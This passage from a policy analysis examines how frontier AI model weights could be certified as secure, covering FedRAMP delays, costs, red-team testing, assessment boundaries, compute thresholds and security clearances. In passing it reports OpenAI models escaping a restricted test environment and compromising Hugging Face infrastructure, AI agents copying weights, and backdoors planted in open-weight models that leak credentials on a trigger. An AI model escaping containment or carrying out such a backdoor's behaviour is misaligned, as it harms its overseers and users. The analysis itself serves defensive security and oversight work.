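First reviews have also taken years. FedRAMP received Microsoft's GCC High, a set of office software for sensitive government data, in April 2020 and authorized it on December 26, 2024. ProPublica reported that the reviewers wanted diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. Microsoft never supplied them in enough detail, and blamed the lack of a standard for drawing them. In the three and a half years to October 2023, FedRAMP's staff spent 480 hours on the review, or about 12 working weeks. Most of the delay was therefore spent waiting for answers, which a larger staff would not have prevented.

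*Cloud Security* (2024), a study of six agencies and 13 cloud providers by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that delays were a common complaint. Providers described slow reviews and high turnover among the officials who had to sign off. One provider heard nothing for months after asking a review board about its application. Agencies complained that providers arrived unprepared and answered questions late.

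| Process | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC | Legislation, December 2019 | First general contract requirements, November 2025 | Almost six years |
| GCC High review | Arrival at FedRAMP, April 2020 | Authorization, December 2024 | Four years and eight months |
| FedRAMP 20x | Announcement of the program | First entry-level certification | More than 17 months |
| FedRAMP's final review, average | Start of review | Decision | About a year before the recent reforms; under 30 days since |

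When a review is slow, systems can also spread or change before it ends. Agencies could use GCC High during its review, and it spread through the government and the defense industry. GAO found that nine agencies were using cloud services without any FedRAMP authorization in the first quarter of fiscal year 2023. If an assessment takes a year and a training cluster changes every month, the certificate will describe a system that the developer has since changed a dozen times.

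Slow approval can even weaken security. In Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026), FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said the old process forced vendors to leave some of their leading security improvements out of the products they offered the government. If the same thing happened to a training cluster, the developer might have to delay changes that would protect its weights.

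Waterman has responded by speeding up the process. He moved most of FedRAMP's staff to final assessments, which cut the average review from a year to under 30 days. Under the newer 20x route, companies replace yearly descriptions with regular measurements of how their security is working. Nicole Thompson, FedRAMP's security director, said participants in the first pilot could report on their security in near real time, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026). Waterman now criticizes the companies for being slow. He said those that can't fix dangerous flaws quickly should not sell to agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026).

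These reforms address much of the complaint about yearly reviews, and a scheme for weights should copy the continuous measurement. But the 30 days cover only FedRAMP's own review, after the company has prepared its evidence. The faster route is also unproven for the most sensitive systems. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, reported that the AI search company Perplexity had earned the first full Class C certification, and that no service had yet reached Class D, the successor to the old High grade. Frontier model weights would presumably need at least Class D. None of the reforms shortens the time agencies take to write binding rules, although a voluntary scheme could start without such rules.

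### Cost and friction

GAO's figures give some idea of what accreditation costs. Eight of the 13 providers estimated what they had spent on FedRAMP authorization between 2020 and 2022. Their estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.55 million. Most of the agencies' estimates of the cost of sponsoring a service fell between $69,000 and $400,000.

The providers included different costs in their figures. One reported $367,000 for its outside assessor alone, while a small business reported $3 million for the assessor, staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. Four providers left out labor and contractor support, so the true average was probably higher. The sample is also too small to represent the industry.

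Even $3.7 million is less than 5 percent of the $78 million that RAND cited as the training cost of GPT-4, so a frontier developer could easily afford the certificate. Working under the rules would be the larger burden. The providers GAO studied had to re-engineer services built for commercial customers, and some duplicated security tools so that they could run a separate government version. A developer cannot separate its research cluster in this way, because its researchers work every day with the weights that need protection, so the whole research staff would have to accept the restrictions.

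To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on research and the new rules make its researchers 5 percent less productive. The loss would be worth $50 million a year, more than 13 times GAO's highest estimate for a certificate. The real loss could be much lower for SL3, which mostly requires familiar measures, and much higher for SL5, which bans interactive coding on the machines that hold the weights. The Defense Department will have to consider such costs because section 1513 of the latest defense authorization act, which covers security for the AI that the department buys, includes a cost-benefit clause.

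High costs also encourage workarounds. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who proposed the escorts, told ProPublica that defense officials had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. He considered this too expensive to do broadly and called escorts "the path of least resistance". AI developers employ many foreign researchers and would have a similar incentive to find workarounds if a standard required citizenship for access to weights.

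The charge that accreditation favors large firms is well founded for cloud services. A cost of $1.55 million is minor for Microsoft but can keep a startup out of the market. Four of GAO's providers, two of them small businesses, had trouble finding an agency willing to sponsor them. FedRAMP has removed that obstacle by letting companies apply for 20x certification without a sponsor. Its advisory committee, FSCAC, also suggested in a 2024 draft that smaller companies could build on security controls already approved for a larger provider and pay only to assess what they add.

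The objection that accreditation would burden small companies is weaker against a scheme limited to frontier developers, since a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is not small. The scheme could still affect a younger company approaching the frontier. That company could rely on its cloud provider for guarded buildings and secure servers, but it would itself have to control who can read the weights. It would also depend more heavily on a few cloud companies, some of which develop competing models. Basing the threshold on what a model can do, and giving companies time to comply after crossing it, would reduce the burden on new entrants.

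### False confidence

The end of the GCC High review is the critics' best evidence that accreditation can mislead. FedRAMP stopped the review in October 2023 and told Microsoft to start again. Microsoft and the Justice Department, which already used the product, objected. After Waterman became director in 2024, a new team looked at evidence for only two of the product's many services. According to ProPublica, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, largely because refusing would have affected agencies that already relied on it.

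FedRAMP attached a report listing the deficiencies and told agencies to examine the product carefully. But many agencies rely on FedRAMP because they don't have the staff for a thorough review. Tony Sager, a former National Security Agency computer scientist, said people had long equated the FedRAMP process with actual security, and he called the result "security theater". Microsoft said it stood by its products and had met the conditions of the authorization.

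People also disagree about what FedRAMP approval is supposed to mean. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, told ProPublica that agencies must decide for themselves whether a service is secure enough, and that FedRAMP only makes sure they have the information to do so. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write the White House's 2024 guidance for FedRAMP, thinks the public expects more than paperwork. Agencies can at least judge the risk to their own data, but no agency is yet responsible for judging the risk from a stolen model.

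AI companies already hold certificates that outsiders could misread. Will reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT has a pilot FedRAMP certification at Class C and that Anthropic has started the process. SC Media reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a restricted testing environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The certification covers a service that agencies use, so the incident does not show that the service was insecure. But a buyer who saw that OpenAI had a FedRAMP certification could easily assume that the government had checked the company's testing environment too.

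Supporters have a good answer to the GCC High example. FedRAMP's reviewers found that they could not vouch for the product, and the failure came when officials approved it anyway. Without the review, agencies would have had only Microsoft's word. Officials could also approve an AI model despite a bad assessment if assessors found its weights poorly protected after thousands of officials had started using it. Assessing the developer before agencies adopt the model would make a refusal more credible.

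Critics also need to show that companies do better without accreditation, and the cases above do not show that. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that Russian intelligence had broken into its own corporate email, and it later found that the intruders had reached some of its source code. The Board saw this as further evidence of poor security across the company. A fair comparison would need breach rates for accredited and unaccredited systems that are equally attractive to attackers, because spies try harder to get into accredited systems, which hold government data.

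### Testing by attack

Adversarial testing addresses the complaint about paper controls more directly. In a red-team exercise, skilled people try to break in as a real attacker would. The federal control catalogue already includes penetration tests and red-team exercises, so an overlay could require them. Nevo's plan, an ambitious version of this idea, would have intelligence agencies attack important AI systems every quarter.

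An assessor working from a checklist verifies that the company implements each control as it claims, while a red team looks for any route to a goal, such as copying a model's weights out of the cluster. The organizers can plant a dummy file the same size as the weights so that the exercise does not create another real copy that someone could steal.

The difference matters because separate weaknesses can combine. Suppose that a developer adopts all 262 of RAND's SL3 controls, and that each has an independent 99 percent chance of working on a given day:

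chance that every control works = 0.99²⁶² ≈ 7 percent

On an average day, two or three controls would be broken. A report that 99 percent of the controls worked would not show whether the broken ones lay on the same route to the weights. In the 2023 email theft, three failures lay on the same route to the email accounts: an old key still worked, it opened accounts it should not have, and nobody noticed the forged login tokens. A red team that started with a copy of that key could have found all three in one exercise.

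Red teams can also test whether people do the job a document assigns them. Microsoft's reviewers could read that an escort supervised each session, but a tester could have asked escorts to run a harmless script with a misleading name and counted how many questioned it. The same exercise would work on the people who approve exports of model weights.

A realistic exercise is also the safest way for a developer to learn how quickly its staff would notice an intruder. The hackers in 2023 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. If the SL5 draft's bandwidth cap stretched the theft of a model to 93 days, a thief who went unnoticed for six weeks would have about 45 percent of it. The developer therefore needs to know its detection time to decide how tight the cap must be.

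A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. If a red team makes *n* independent attempts and fails every time, the highest chance of success per attempt that is still plausible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After eight failed break-in attempts, or two years of quarterly tests, the chance that an attack would succeed could still be as high as 31 percent. Showing that it is below 1 percent would take about 300 failed attempts. Both figures assume that the testers are as capable as the real attacker. A commercial team with a dozen people and a few weeks can tell a developer little about an operation by 1,000 experts over several years, and it cannot lawfully threaten an employee's family. Its results also become outdated as the cluster changes.

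Developers therefore need both methods. Checking controls covers routes that the testers had no time to try, while testing shows whether the controls work together. FedRAMP already required penetration tests for its Moderate and High services, so adding a test to the requirements is not enough. The testers must try to steal the weights, and they must be free to start from a research machine or an employee's account, not just the public service. The certificate should state who the testers were, how long they had, what access they started with and how far they got. Officials should decide before the test which results would rule out approval, so that they cannot relax the standard afterward for a model that agencies already depend on.

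## What a certificate would have to cover

An assessor checking how well a developer guards its weights has to know where the weights are. Under the Risk Management Framework, an organization addresses this during preparation. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue that matches security rules to one another, lists the tasks: the organization identifies the assets that need protection, then determines the assessment boundary, which the Risk Management Framework calls the authorization boundary. The boundary depends largely on the asset. A boundary for protecting an agency's data goes around the servers that handle the agency's requests, while one for protecting the weights has to include every machine that holds a copy or can make one.

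The proposals cover different assets, so they would certify different parts of the same company. Even at a single training site, existing standards give an assessor little to check in some of the most important places.

### Gaps in existing standards at a training site

The Foundation for American Innovation assessed how well widely used security standards, including SP 800-53, SP 800-171 and ISO/IEC 27001, fit a data center that one company owns, shares with no one and uses only to train frontier models. It found that many of the controls are still sound, but the standards assume an architecture that a training cluster does not have.

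Most companies inspect traffic where it enters or leaves their network and filter it between internal segments. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators over a dedicated network called a fabric, which has no points where a company could inspect traffic or enforce a rule. Guo and Tomlinson note that accelerators also use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read another's memory without involving the second machine's operating system. Security software running on that operating system may never detect the transfer.

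The volume of traffic inside a cluster would alone defeat most monitoring. Suppose a hypothetical cluster has 10,000 accelerators, each with a 400-gigabit-per-second link. Together the links can carry 4 million gigabits per second. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, come to 8,000 gigabits, so the links can carry 500 copies every second. A thief who moves one copy between racks adds almost nothing to the normal traffic. An assessor should therefore concentrate on the storage systems and the exits, where a transfer of that size would stand out.

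Those storage systems hold checkpoints, which are saved states of the model. A failed machine can halt a training run that has gone on for weeks, so the developer saves checkpoints regularly to restart from. Each one is also a portable copy of the model. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards do not adequately control access to checkpoints or protect them from tampering. An ordinary backup policy can make theft easier because it encourages a company to keep several copies in different places.

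The management network may never carry the weights, but it has to be inside the boundary too, because an intruder there could spread through the whole cluster. The Foundation recommends treating this network as "Tier-0", a security term for systems that control all the others. Firmware is harder to include. Accelerators, network cards and switches run their own, and so few companies make this equipment that a buyer has little power to demand changes. An assessor can check which version a switch runs, but needs the manufacturer's cooperation to learn whether that version is trustworthy.

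The remaining gaps concern stray signals and the response to an intrusion. Data center standards rarely require adequate protection against electromagnetic eavesdropping outside classified settings. They also lack common terms for events such as the theft of weights or the poisoning of a checkpoint, so two companies could report the same event differently. Managers also have a financial reason to wait for stronger evidence before stopping a cluster to investigate. If a cluster costs $1 billion a year to run, each idle day wastes about $2.7 million. A certificate should require the developer to decide in advance which alarms stop a run and who can give the order.

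Until a dedicated standard exists, the Foundation would start from the catalogue's high-impact baseline and document where the fabric and the management network need substitute controls. This would help at the training site, but the Foundation deliberately left out shared sites, other ownership arrangements and data centers that serve customers, where many of a developer's other copies of the weights are.

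### One developer's copies under four schemes

Suppose a developer trained a trillion-parameter model for 90 days at a site it shares with nobody, and kept one checkpoint from each day. It serves the public through two commercial clouds, with 200 running copies in each. It also sells a version fine-tuned (trained a little further) for government work, with five copies running in an accredited enclave. Five machines at its main office can read the weights directly because researchers there study how the model works. That makes 500 copies, not counting those in the memory of the training chips.

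| Place | Federal cloud boundary | Rule limited to AI the Pentagon acquires | RAND's SL3 controls | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training site, 90 checkpoints | Outside, except perhaps systems that send updates to the enclave | Depends on the wording | Inside | Inside, as a weight enclave |
| Two commercial clouds, 400 copies | Outside | Probably outside | Inside | Not permitted for a protected model |
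| Government enclave, 5 copies | Inside | Inside | Inside | Permitted only without a link to outside networks |
| Office, 5 copies | Outside | Probably outside | Inside | Researchers may query the model but not read its weights |

**Federal cloud boundary.** A conventional boundary covers the five copies of the weights in the government enclave, or 1 percent of the total. To guard against sabotage, the assessor could reasonably add the system that delivers new versions to the enclave. The two commercial clouds may hold their own federal certificates, but those cover what the cloud companies run, such as buildings and servers, and not the developer's decisions about which of its employees can download the weights.

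**Pentagon acquisitions.** The reach of a rule for AI that the Pentagon buys depends on what "AI" means. If it means the system delivered, the rule stops at the enclave. If it means the model and whatever the developer built it from, the rule extends back to the training site. A rule meant to prevent theft should cover both the fine-tuned government weights and the weights in the commercial clouds. The two differ slightly, so a lawyer could argue that they are separate products, but a thief who copied the commercial weights would have nearly everything of value in the government version.

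**SL3.** RAND designed its controls to protect weights, whoever the customer is, so an assessor applying them would check all four kinds of place where the weights go. The cloud companies would have to supply some of the evidence, since the developer cannot inspect their buildings or server firmware on its own. A boundary drawn to prevent theft can still omit systems that matter for sabotage. For example, a machine that collects training data from the web may be unable to read the weights but able to poison them. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo described RAND's earlier work as concerned specifically with keeping the weights confidential.

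**SL5.** Under the draft, the company would have to change its layout before it could be certified. The training site could become a weight enclave. The office could connect to the same isolated network, but its five machines would lose their direct access unless the developer built an enclave in that building. The public service would have to end or use a different model. Even the government enclave might not qualify, because agency staff normally reach it from their own networks. The developer could avoid these consequences by designating only the model's successor for SL5 protection.

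Because of these differences, it matters what is being certified. FedRAMP certifies a service, ICD 705 a room, and CMMC a contractor's network. A buyer who wants to know whether a thief could obtain a particular model needs a certificate for the model itself. That certificate should list every place that may hold the model's weights and the controls that apply there, and identify any place that has not been assessed.

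The register would change daily during training. Guo and Tomlinson warn that traditional audits capture a single moment, while AI data centers need automated records of each contact with the data. An annual inspection of the imaginary developer could list 90 checkpoints and miss all of those from the next run. The assessor would do better to test how the register works by picking a checkpoint and tracing who has opened it, then searching the storage systems for very large files that the register omits. A terabyte is hard to hide from that search, although a thief could split or disguise the file.

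### Assets beyond the main copies

**Algorithms.** According to Thiergart and colleagues, the assets that SL5 must protect include the model's inputs and outputs, as well as research and software that could help a rival build a comparable model. The choice of assets affects the building as well as the network, because a developer guarding only weights and cryptographic keys would follow fewer of the ICD 705 rules than one that also wants to stop sabotage or the theft of techniques. RAND leaves each organization to decide which techniques are worth protecting. Since no assessor could check a complete list of them, algorithms probably need a separate certificate with more modest claims.

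**Training data.** Some training data is secret, but tampering is a danger even when all of it is public. Guo and Tomlinson want operators to keep custody records for data from its arrival until it influences the weights. Taken literally, that would be very hard to verify, because each training step changes many weights and nobody can say which document caused which change. More practically, the records could start where outside data enters the developer's systems and show which files went into each training run. Investigators who later found a poisoned file could identify the checkpoints that came after it.

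**Unreleased models.** A developer may use a model internally for months before release, or never release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with a safety review before each advance. In it, OpenAI also says that it is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. A certificate that began at release would not cover that model while OpenAI withheld it. Unreleased models may also have fewer safeguards. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, with particular attention to non-public systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices include watching for channels through which an AI agent could copy model weights. Agents with access to the cluster should therefore count as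 users within the certificate's boundary, with permissions that an assessor can test.

**Derived models.** A compressed copy of the weights can do most of what the original does, so it should stay inside the boundary automatically. A smaller model trained on the original's answers has new weights and may lack the dangerous abilities, so automatic coverage could be wasteful. The certificate should still cover it by default until tests show that it falls below the threshold, since the developer is best placed to run them.

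**Outside testers and contractors.** RUSI (2026), a British defense think tank, examined the risks of giving independent evaluators access to closed models before and after deployment. Contractors pose similar risks. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model is different from copying its weights, so a certificate for weights need not cover every outside account. It should cover any account that can read the weight files, change permissions or run code on the machines that hold them.

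**Foreign sites.** Cheap land and energy attract AI data centers to other countries, including in Southeast Asia. Lee (2025) warns in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* that this can increase the risks, and she treats geopolitics as a layer of security alongside hardware, networks and physical access. A foreign government might order a local operator to open the building, and American inspectors might not be able to enter without that government's consent. If one of the imaginary developer's clouds runs copies abroad, a certificate limited to US sites would not cover them. The developer could bring those copies under the same controls, or serve foreign customers from the United States with slower responses.

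### Deciding which models count

Somebody must decide which models deserve a boundary before anyone can draw it. A capability threshold fits the purpose of protection most closely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that the developers' policies it first studied in 2024 all used such thresholds, for capabilities such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The policies call for stronger protection of a model's weights as the model approaches a threshold.

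A developer can test only a model that already exists, so stronger protection has to begin before the test that would trigger it. Suppose tests on day 60 of the imaginary run show that the model has crossed a threshold. By then, 60 checkpoints are in storage, and a thief with enough computing power could steal one from just below the threshold and finish the training. Tests can also miss abilities that a more skilled user would find.

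A compute threshold counts the arithmetic used in training, which a developer can estimate before it starts. For a standard language model in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the usual approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to calculate an answer and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the threshold were 10²⁶, the developer would know months ahead that the run needed protection.

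A count of operations is a poor guide to danger, though. A derived model with 20 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens of the large model's answers, needs about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, 500 times fewer than the large model, yet it might inherit a dangerous skill. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, notes that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge tend to make it cheaper to reproduce. If the number of operations needed fell by half every year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations today would take one-eighth as many in three years, and new models with that capability would fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, the rule would still require protection for the original model, even if similar ones were widely available. A scheme therefore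 needs a way to lower the threshold and to release old models from the requirement.

The SL5 draft leaves designation to the developer, which chooses the capability thresholds and decides which models have passed them. This lets the people who know a model best act early, but designation is expensive, so a company under commercial pressure has a reason to delay it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* assessed the published safety frameworks of 12 developers and found many commitments too vague to show whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54 percent, triple the median of about 18 percent. The scores cover risk management in general, not weight security, but they suggest that an assessor could rarely prove from such a framework that a developer should have designated a model and did not.

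The government's current approach to reviewing models before release is no clearer. The White House has asked developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release under a framework that it will not publish. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* relays a report that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers. A "top-tier" threshold rises as models improve, but a developer starting a training run cannot know whether a rival's release will push its model out of the top tier. A review 30 days before release is also too late for weight security, since the checkpoints may have existed for months by then.

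*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a public compute or capability screen that officials would update while keeping their detailed tests classified. Export controls already work this way. Companies can look up the encryption strength or processor performance that brings a product under the rules without learning how the government assesses the product.

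For weights, combining a published compute threshold with capability tests seems best. The threshold would cover large runs from the first day, and the tests would add smaller models that turned out to be dangerous. Developers could designate further models but could not exempt one on their own. An assessor would need to confirm the size of a run from computing records, because a company could otherwise split one run into several and report each as below the threshold.

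### Models with published weights

Even a developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to keep them secret until publication, because it may still find a danger and decide not to publish them. After publication, the concern is whether users receive the weights the developer released.

Someone can alter a published model and pass it on under the original name. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor, a behavior that appears only in response to a trigger, in an open-weight model from Alibaba, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). When they ran the model in a coding tool and gave it the trigger, it exposed the project's credentials. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters. In a model with 7 billion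 parameters, that would be 1.4 million parameters, too few for an ordinary performance test to detect the change reliably.

A cryptographic signature lets users detect such changes without testing the model's behavior. The developer calculates a short fingerprint of the file, signs it with a secret key and publishes the result. A user recalculates the fingerprint and checks it against the signature, and a change to even one parameter produces a mismatch. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organizations to establish where a model came from before they study its behavior, and to record a missing signature as an open risk, according to Help Net Security. The signature is reliable only if the developer keeps control of the key, and it cannot reveal sabotage during training. A certificate for published weights should therefore cover the signing key, the release process and the training pipeline, but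 not bandwidth caps or other measures against copying.

Under the federal impact categories, an official might rate published weights low for confidentiality and high for integrity. The civilian high water mark would then require confidentiality controls that the weights do not need, while the separate ratings in CNSSI 1253 would avoid them. The agency's questions and documents still need confidentiality, and if the agency fine-tunes the model on sensitive data, the new weights may need it too.

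## Who would be qualified to assess, and who would vet the staff

An assessor checking a register of a model's copies has to see where each copy is stored, who can access it and which weaknesses the developer hasn't fixed. She also has to know how foreign intelligence services break in, so that she can judge whether the protection would stop them. The government classifies much of that knowledge and shares it only with people who have security clearances. Who can do the assessment therefore depends heavily on the clearance rules, which officials wrote with defense contractors in mind.

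### How a company gets a clearance

The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), also known as 32 CFR part 117, contains the main rules for protecting classified information that the government discloses to contractors or that contractors develop. Even weights worth a billion dollars are ordinary company property, outside these rules, unless an official classifies them. If the Pentagon trained a copy of a model on classified data, the new weights would probably be classified, but the developer's original would not.

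Suppose that a developer with no classified work wants clearances for itself and for the 50 people who guard its weights. The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the part of the rules on clearing companies, and the part on employees together require the following steps:

1. The company finds a sponsor, because it cannot apply for itself. The sponsor must be a government agency or a company that already has a clearance.
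2. The government confirms that it needs the company to see classified information. The need normally comes from a classified contract, although bidding for one can be enough.
3. The company shows that it operates under US law and in US territory, has a record of lawful conduct, and is not under an unacceptable degree of foreign control.
4. Its senior manager, its facility security officer and the official in charge of insider threats all obtain clearances. The last two must be US citizens.
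5. The government investigates each employee who needs classified information for the contract.
6. If the company wants to keep classified material on its premises, it obtains a separate approval for storage.

The developer in the example fails at the start because no agency needs the developer's weight custodians to see anything classified. A contract would solve only part of the problem. Under the eCFR rules on employees, a company may request clearances only for the minimum number of people its classified work requires, and may not build a "cache of cleared employees". A developer hired to install a model in a Secret cloud could request clearances for the installers, but not for the researchers who read the same weights at its training site. The government can also end the company's clearance once the need for it ends.

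A facility clearance would be a poor certificate of weight security. It concerns access to classified information, and the rules forbid companies from using it in advertising, so a developer could not present it to customers as evidence that its weights were secure.

There are two alternatives to the usual process. An agency can sponsor a limited clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract or circumstance. It must explain why the need is compelling and formally accept the risk, and the clearance is valid only for that agency. The other route is through the Department of Homeland Security. *6 U.S.C. § 662*, a statute reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the department to let owners and operators of critical infrastructure, and anyone else the secretary considers appropriate, apply for clearances. Under the related regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *DHS CCIPP*, the department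 also takes on duties like those of a company's own security officer.

The Homeland Security route could bring classified warnings to a developer's head of security and a few colleagues. But it exists to share information about cyber threats, so using it to vet hundreds of researchers would go far beyond its purpose and would probably require new legislation.

Foreign investors complicate the third step. The government considers whether a foreign interest could influence the company's management in a way that exposes classified information or disrupts classified work. It weighs several factors together, including the size of the stake and any record of espionage against the United States. A small stake does not necessarily prevent a clearance, but an applicant under foreign influence stays ineligible until it takes measures that satisfy the government. A change in ownership or debt can lead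 to another review, which is awkward for developers that raise money every few months.

Some companies under foreign influence must also wait for the agency that controls certain information to agree before they can see it, according to ISOO, the National Archives office that oversees the program. This information includes communications security and compartmented intelligence, both of which would help a developer understand how a state might attack it.

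Employees who are not US citizens cannot get an ordinary clearance. In rare cases, the government gives them limited access because they have unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs and no available citizen has. This access excludes Top Secret, intelligence and communications security information. A permanent resident who had run a developer's security team for ten years therefore could not read an intelligence report about a plan to steal that developer's weights.

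### What an uncleared assessor cannot test

Classified information may be given only to an "authorized person," whom the eCFR defines as someone who is eligible, has signed a nondisclosure agreement and needs to know the information. Suppose the NSA has learned that a foreign service can copy data from a particular model of network switch. It cannot tell an uncleared assessor, who can check only for attacks she knows about. She finds that the switch has the latest firmware and passes it in good faith.

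If she had a clearance, she could learn about the switch but could not explain the problem to network engineers who lacked one. Agencies can sometimes issue an unclassified warning with an unexplained instruction, such as "replace this model". But a sudden order to remove one switch might alert the foreign service that somebody had discovered its method. An agency may decide that protecting its source matters more than fixing one company's network.

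The same concern limits the intelligence-agency tests that Nevo proposes. A developer's monitoring might record an attack and reveal an undisclosed software flaw to people without clearances, so the agencies would probably hold back their best methods. A developer that passed the test would still not know how it would fare against an intelligence service that used its best methods.

How much an assessor needs classified information depends on the security level. Commercial security firms know most of the methods that criminals and insiders use, so an uncleared assessor can do nearly all the work at SL3. At SL5, an assessor without classified information would be unaware of much of what distinguishes the attacker from an ordinary criminal.

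A firm that assesses a developer also becomes a target, because after one assessment it knows where the copies of the weights are, which employees approve exports and which weaknesses remain unfixed. If one firm assesses all the frontier developers, a thief who breaks into its network obtains this information about every one of them.

An assessor can reduce the danger by keeping her notes on a machine at the developer's site and taking away only her conclusions and a cryptographic fingerprint that would reveal any later change to the notes. She rarely needs to read the weights. Her employer should meet at least the security level it certifies. The Defense Department similarly requires firms that assess contractors under CMMC to first pass an assessment of their own systems.

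### Four possible assessors

The candidates differ in expertise and in whom they answer to. The table assumes that no new law gives any of them a right of entry.

| Assessor | What it may see | Threat intelligence it can use | Who pays | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited private firm | Whatever its contract allows | Public and commercial reports; classified reports only with a clearance and a need to know | Usually the developer | The developer, unless an official relies on the firm's report |
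| Defense or intelligence agency | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Classified reports and the agency's own knowledge of attack methods | Taxpayers | An official for government information; nobody yet for private weights |
| Cleared team under CAISI, NIST's AI center | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Classified reports that other agencies choose to share | Taxpayers | Nobody yet |
| The developer itself | Everything | Its own records, commercial reports and any warnings it receives | The developer | Its executives, although much of the harm would fall on others |

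Private firms conduct FedRAMP assessments, and OpenAI has proposed a federal framework in which CAISI would certify such firms to examine frontier developers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that a pool of qualified firms does not meaningfully exist. OpenAI's framework includes grants to help create one, though creating one would take years. Any requirement that developers pass an outside audit therefore depends on institutions that still need to be built.

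Khan also raises the familiar problem that companies hire and pay their own auditors. She names rotation and independent selection as standard remedies. Rotation is a particular risk for weights because every new firm learns where the copies and weaknesses are. Independent selection avoids this, since a government office could hire one firm for several years with money from a common fund that developers pay into. If a classified contract with that office required the firm to see secret threat reports, the office could also sponsor the firm's clearance.

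More radically, Khan suggests that the government do the assessments itself. Private assessors make sense when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors would not depend on the developers for fees, and they could work more closely with classified data. She accepts that the number of assessments could grow as developers release more versions and use more models internally, and she considers a mix of government and private assessors reasonable.

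Some invented figures suggest that she is right about the scale. If one developer's yearly assessment takes 12 people three months, and four break-in tests a year each take 12 people one month, each developer needs 84 person-months of work a year. Five developers would need 420 person-months, or 35 full-time staff, who would cost $17.5 million a year at $500,000 each, including overheads. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI as a whole. The $17.5 million leaves out classified offices and computers, and hiring 35 people with the right skills might be harder than funding them.

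An intelligence agency already has many such people, and a procedure under which somebody takes responsibility. *ICS 705-2*, an intelligence community standard, describes a SCIF's accreditation letter as a formal statement on behalf of the head of an intelligence agency. If the SCIF meets the requirements without waivers, the standard requires other intelligence agencies to accept it as accredited. A similar arrangement for weights would spare developers a separate assessment by every agency that buys their models.

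Intelligence agencies' other work could conflict with assessing developers. An agency that breaks into foreign networks may want to keep secret a software flaw that a developer needs to know about. Foreign customers may also distrust a company that opens its internal systems to a US intelligence agency. The NSA already has a role in the government's dealings with developers. According to De Mooy, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 assigned a group led by the agency to design the framework for access to models before release. But testing a model's abilities requires much less access than inspecting the machines and people that protect its weights.

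As a civilian body, CAISI would be easier for foreign customers to accept, but it lacks much of what the work requires. Khan reports that it does not yet have workable arrangements for clearing its staff to receive other agencies' secrets, or for those agencies to contribute to its work. Classified computing would be a large additional expense. Khan was discussing tests of model capabilities, but a security team would face the same gaps.

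Hiring also risks conflicts of interest, because most people who understand a frontier training cluster have worked for a frontier developer. An official might assess a former employer, or be reluctant to fail a company where she hoped to work next. To prevent this, Khan recommends conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period between jobs.

Splitting the work looks more practical than giving it all to one body. A private firm could check patching, access permissions, logs and locks. A small cleared team at CAISI, with specialists on loan from the NSA, could handle supply chains, stray signals and other subjects where classified knowledge matters. Neither group's report would amount to accepting the risk, so a law or executive order would still have to name the official who signs off on it.

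### The SL5 draft's self-accreditation

Thiergart and colleagues chose the fourth assessor in the table. Under their SL5 draft, either the company's chief security officer or its site security manager accredits its secure buildings. In government practice, according to *ICS 705-1*, a site security manager is responsible for security during construction and reports to a separate accrediting official. Under the draft, the same person could oversee the building work and then decide whether it was good enough.

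There is a practical case for letting a developer's chief security officer accredit its site. No official has the job of accrediting a building that holds only a company's property, so a developer that waited for an official to do it could not begin. The chief security officer also knows the site better than any visitor would. But she works for executives who want to use it. If she finds a gap in the shielding that would take two months to repair, she has to choose between signing anyway and delaying her employer's schedule, and no outsider will see how she decided.

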